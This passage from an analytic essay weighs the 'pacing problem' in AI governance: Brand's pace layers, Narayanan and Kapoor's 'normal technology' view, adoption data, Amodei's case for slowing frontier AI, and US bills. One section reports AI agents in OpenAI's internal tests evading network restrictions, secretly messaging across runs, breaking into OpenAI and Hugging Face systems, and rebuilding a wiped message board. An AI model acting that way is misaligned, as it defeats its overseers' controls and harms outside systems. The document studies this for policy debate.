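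Scholars of science and technology have a different objection, which doesn't depend on a preference for less regulation. They think "law lag" misdescribes how law and technology are related. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, argues that the two shape each other from the start. Patents, contracts and liability rules help determine which inventions get financed, so every technology develops under existing law. Meg Leta Jones, in *Does Technology Drive Law?* (2018), criticizes lawyers for treating technology as an outside force that law reacts to.

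The historian of science Benjamin Hurlbut asks who benefits from the story that law can't keep up with technology. In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar, in California, to agree on precautions for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. People often describe the meeting as responsible scientists acting before a slow government could. Hurlbut argues that this version lets scientists decide which risks are worth discussing and when the public may join in. A technology company gains a similar advantage when it tells legislators they can't keep up.

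Events since ChatGPT give these critics some support. In March 2023, four months after the chatbot's release, Italy's data protection authority used a regulation the EU had adopted in 2016 to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about a month. The Digital Omnibus shows that the EU can also legislate quickly when it wants to. The Commission submitted its proposal on 19 November 2025 (Council of the EU, 2026), and the finished regulation appeared eight months later, on 24 July 2026. The original Act had taken more than three years. The same regulation that postponed the high-risk rules also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and that ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Hurrying one rule while delaying others looks more like a choice of priorities than a general inability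 to keep up.

The critics can overstate this. Almost any delay looks like a choice in hindsight, and the EU couldn't have produced the missing standards just by wanting them. Existing law also leaves real gaps. Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar who contributed to the 2011 book, more usefully divides the "lag" into separate problems. A new technology may need restrictions that don't yet exist. An old rule may be unclear when applied to it, cover too much or too little, or no longer serve a purpose. Only some of these problems call for a new statute. A court can settle an unclear rule, and an agency can often adjust one that is too broad. Bennett Moses also warns that rules written for a single technology tend to leave gaps and become outdated along with it.

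### Two speeds or six

The pacing problem has two speeds, one for technology and one for the institutions that oversee it. Brand's model has six, and none is assigned to technology. French complains that law and ethics both lag behind technology. In Brand's scheme, ethics would belong mostly to culture, which ought to move more slowly than governance. If public morals have not caught up with AI, French has reason for alarm, but Brand would expect the lag. Two speeds also can't describe the delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules, because the bottleneck was in the standards committees and national authorities that sit between the legislature and the companies.

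The larger disagreement is over whether slowness is a defect. Marchant grants that it has uses, since early rules can lock in an inferior technology and one purpose of law is to provide stability. He quotes Chief Justice Warren Burger's remark that it is not the law's role "to keep fully in pace with science". But he treats these benefits as exceptions to a general problem, whereas Brand thinks slow layers exist to test changes that start in the fast ones.

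The AI Act offers some support for both the pacing problem and Brand's model. If the EU had adopted the Act within 18 months of its proposal, it would have done so before ChatGPT appeared, and the text would probably have included little about general-purpose models. The slow negotiation let lawmakers learn from a fast product, much as Brand says a slow layer should. The later postponement did not have this benefit, because lawmakers were waiting for paperwork.

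The remedies also differ in principle. Marchant wants law that can adapt as fast as technology requires, while Brand wants each layer to respect the pace of the others. In practice, Marchant's soft law would give governance both fast and slow layers, with committees often revising guidelines under statutes that rarely change, which seems compatible with Brand's model. The EU's AI Act has a similar structure and leaves technical detail to standards, but the EU had to postpone part of the Act because the standards were late.

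## The view that slow institutions still set the pace

Brand wrote that fast gets all the attention but "slow has all the power". If that holds for AI, how fast companies improve their models matters less than how firms, professions and governments adopt them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case for this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy and society, but over decades. Their "normal" technologies include ones as consequential as electricity and the internet.

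They adapted their framework from the theory of how innovations spread, with some influence from Jeffrey Ding, who studies the rivalry between countries over AI. Because they did not base their case on Brand, any agreement with him is some independent evidence for the view they share.

### From invention to use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's progress into invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion, and argue that each has its own speed limit. In slides for a talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan follows one example through the stages. Researchers invent large language models, and a company builds one into a code editor. Some people then use the editor to make simple apps for themselves. Much later, perhaps, people come to expect software fitted to each user. A better model speeds up the first step but may do little for the last. Similarly, electricity brought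 factory owners large gains only after they had rearranged their factories around it.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so society has many chances to intervene between a laboratory's result and its effects. They also complain that people confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of users overnight, but they may not use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose one on any given day. ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users quickly but apparently took another year to reach 200 million. In a 2024 survey, about 12 per cent of American doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before.

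Their 2025 essay also discussed a much-publicized survey finding that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI. That use amounted to between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, a later version of the same research, puts use at 45 per cent of adults under 65 in late 2024, and the share of working hours at 1 to 7 per cent. Unlike the essay, it describes adoption as rapid. Workers took up generative AI faster than they had the personal computer, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. Both interpretations fit the figures, because many people were using generative AI for very little of their time.

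### Wide use, small effects

Those numbers are old by the standards of AI, and adoption has risen since. The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI in any part of their work. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* charts the share that said yes, which rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent by early October 2026. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the October figure was 40.7 per cent (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, 2026). Businesses had expected less overall, with between 20 and 23 per cent of those surveyed from December to May expecting to be using AI six months later (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026).

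*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census figures with two much higher counts. In September, 55.9 per cent of the American businesses whose payments pass through the finance company Ramp paid for an AI product. Nearly nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organizations regularly used AI, but over a third of the respondents worked for organizations with revenue above a billion dollars. Very small businesses hardly appear in McKinsey's figure, whereas the Census figure counts every business equally, regardless of size.

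The better evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view is that firms using AI report little change. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on jobs or productivity over the previous three years. At most, then, about one in seven firms using AI noticed an effect. Most executives used AI themselves, for an average of an hour and a half a week. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that in the Census Bureau's survey of November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7 per cent of firms said AI had not changed their total employment, and the rest split almost evenly between gains and losses.

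The same executives expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. That gain would be real but modest for a technology whose makers talk of fitting a century's progress into a few years. Executives may be poor judges of this, and they answered before the models of late 2026 existed.

A critic can accept all these figures and still dispute the inference drawn from them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, grants that the effects of AI may arrive gradually, but only "at first". It argues that slow effects so far do not show that AI will go on behaving like earlier technologies, because a process that speeds up later can also look slow at the start.

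Narayanan and Kapoor have made testable predictions, while Brand's diagram offers none. One is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares professional forecasters with the best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. In early 2025 the professionals led by 20 points per question. On questions from May to August 2026 they led by 0.26, a statistical tie. The prediction has narrowly held, but the AI systems closed nearly the whole gap in about a year.

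### Delay and control

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a research organization called STABL, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the argument for a time when AI is much stronger. They assume that capabilities will keep improving quickly, but still hold that the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast AI transforms society.

Kapoor and his colleagues use medicine as their example. Some people think a superintelligent AI would soon cure nearly every disease. A sceptic replies that AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years because of safety risks and regulation. They agree with the sceptic that trials are the bottleneck, but think the sceptic should also ask whether regulators could make trials faster, for instance by accepting some tests on computer models.

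Kapoor and colleagues call institutions an important source of stability but also say that they need serious reform. This position is more useful than Brand's reassurance that slow government is doing its job. They criticize people who defend every existing profession and procedure against AI, and cite the resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They argue that slowness can protect people or merely delay a benefit, and that one has to look at the particular institution to tell which.

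Their evidence supports only part of Brand's line, though. It shows that slow institutions delay the effects of AI, but power would mean deciding what those effects are. A hospital that takes five years to adopt a diagnostic system, then buys whatever the supplier is selling, has delayed the system's use but decided very little. To show that slow institutions have the power, one would need cases of an institution refusing a use of AI or changing its terms.

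### Voters and an emergency order

American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on them on 3 November 2026, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

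Investors had sped up construction, as Breunig complained, but here people in a slow layer did more than delay it. The towns imposed limits that the companies had not chosen. These limits are local, so a company that loses a vote in one county can look for land in another, and its engineers can keep improving models in the data centres it already has. The voters were also mostly protecting their water and their bills, and keeping a data centre out of town gives them no say over what the models do.

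Governments can also act quickly. In June 2026 the US government reportedly suspended foreign nationals' access to a new Anthropic model within days of its release. If that is what happened, officials responded faster than most companies could have bought the product. An executive branch can issue an order without waiting for a legislature to vote, whereas the EU took years to pass its AI Act. Both are governance in Brand's sense, so the layer has no single speed.

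How fast a government can act depends on the task as well as the procedure. An official can order a company to stop without knowing much about how its product works. Writing the conditions under which the company may carry on takes more knowledge and time, as the late standards for the AI Act showed. A government may therefore be able to stop a product before it has the means to supervise it. The June suspension is also a poor example of slow layers having the power, because the government could act through its authority over a company, and being slow contributed nothing.

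### Amodei's case for slowing down

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks waiting for institutions to adapt has become too dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he calls on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He says he rejected the idea when others proposed it in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now thinks even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

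Two things changed Amodei's mind. First, he says AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. He fears that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, in an incident at OpenAI, a group of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

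*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how, between May and July, agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got round network restrictions and passed messages between runs that the company meant to keep separate. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, but they built another within days of the tests restarting.

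This is the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor. They say that risks arise when people deploy AI, but here the damage reached another company while the models were still unreleased. They could reply that running agents on a network is already a kind of deployment, and that better limits outside the model are the sort of remedy they favour. That may be right, but those limits were the laboratory's own, and none of the institutions that slow AI's spread through the economy stood between the agents and Hugging Face.

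Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this is legally difficult without government support.
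3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with some means of checking that everyone complies.

When Amodei wrote, the only binding commitment was to give outside evaluators access, and it applied only to Anthropic. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, soon promised the same for his company. In October, Anthropic (2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had received this access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI made agreements with four outside groups in November. These measures make it easier to see what the companies are doing but don't require them to slow down. Amodei defends putting oversight before a slowdown, arguing that nobody would trust a promise to slow down that outsiders couldn't check.

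### Doubts about pacing

More than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies had signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, which asks for less than Amodei does. It calls on the government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, so that the option exists if the world needs it.

Tim Fist and Saif Khan (2026), of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, examined the letter in an essay on the blog Noahpinion. They call "pacing" vague and say that slowing AI would be a drastic step because it could delay medical and economic benefits. They also find the evidence of acceleration unclear. Anthropic's report on one of its models suggests that capabilities have moved onto a steeper trend, but an independent index from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. The index does not refute Amodei, because he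 dates the change to that summer and August was early to detect it.

Researchers also disagree about how near AI is to doing research alone. According to Fist and Khan, Anthropic gave its models and two human researchers the same open problem in AI safety and about the same amount of time, five to seven days. The models improved performance by 97 per cent and the humans by 23 per cent. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote in an open-ended test. They think AI is pulling ahead on tasks whose results a computer can check and lagging on the rest. How soon AI can do research alone would then depend largely on which kind of task makes up most of AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that self-improvement would not remove the limits outside the technology, but they admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis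 was more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happened.

Despite their doubts, Fist and Khan want the government to prepare. They fear that frightened politicians would respond to a serious accident with a crude measure, such as a proposed ban on data centres. Their own version of pacing involves identifying the kinds of automated research that carry severe risks and encouraging companies to move people and computers from that research into safety work and into spreading existing AI more widely. They also want to extend the American lead over other countries. As a reader objected in a comment under the essay, a country extends its lead by developing stronger models, which is the activity they propose to restrain.

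Rivalry is the practical obstacle to any such plan. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that each company can slow only its own work, so one that paused alone might lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. They add that investors have already funded rapid development, and cite an estimate that Anthropic made agreements for up to $517 billion of computing in eleven months. Amodei himself says democracies can slow down only so much if they want to stay ahead of China, and considers the more ambitious kinds of global agreement unlikely.

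The argument is sound about a full pause by one company, but it does not excuse companies from smaller steps. A company that spends an extra month testing a model does not lose its place at the frontier. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for an even easier step, which is for each laboratory to publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. Any company could do this without waiting for its rivals, and the results would add real measurements to a debate about speed that has so far had few.

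### The bills in Congress

No company can bind the others, so Amodei needs a government to do it. *The strongest AI bills yet*, from the AI policy publication Transformer (2026), describes three major proposals before the US Congress. None was law as of 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of frontier AI, and let the government block dangerous models.

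Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to Amodei's plan. It would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

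If the new Congress passed the draft as soon as it was seated in January 2027, most of it would take effect in July 2028. Amodei's 6 to 12 months end between March and September 2027, and OpenAI has aimed to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Fist and Khan. If Amodei is even roughly right about the danger, it would come before most of the law took effect. Kapoor and his colleagues expect the change to take decades. If so, 18 months is a short delay, and a regulator could use it to hire people who understand the subject.

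### Would Brand slow the fast layer?

Pacing is partly an application of Brand's model. Amodei wants the fast part of the system to wait while people, who work more slowly, check its output, and Brand's "slow disposes" means little if nobody has time to decide what to do with what the fast layers propose.

But Brand also says that each layer should keep its own pace, and he never suggested that a legislature should choose the speed of technology. A law limiting how fast companies may improve their models looks rather like the Soviet five-year plans he condemned.

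Almost any restraint slows a company down, so Brand's rule can't forbid everything that does. It makes more sense as a rule against setting the speed directly. Under the MONITOR Act's approval requirement, a company that got better at testing could release models as often as it liked. Brand could accept that requirement as an ordinary limit set by a slow layer. A fixed ceiling on capability growth would bind the company however well it tested, and would be much harder to reconcile with his rule. Amodei's phrase about "unchecked" progress suggests that he wants the first kind of limit, at least where checking is possible. Fist and Khan's plan to shift effort into spreading AI would narrow the gap by helping slower organizations catch up.

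The rule also assumes that a fast layer has a natural pace. Fashion may have one, since people tire of clothes at a rate that governments don't set. But the pace of frontier AI depends on how much computing power investors will pay for and how much of their research AI companies delegate to their models. People made both choices within the past few years, so a government that changed them would not be interfering with a natural pace.
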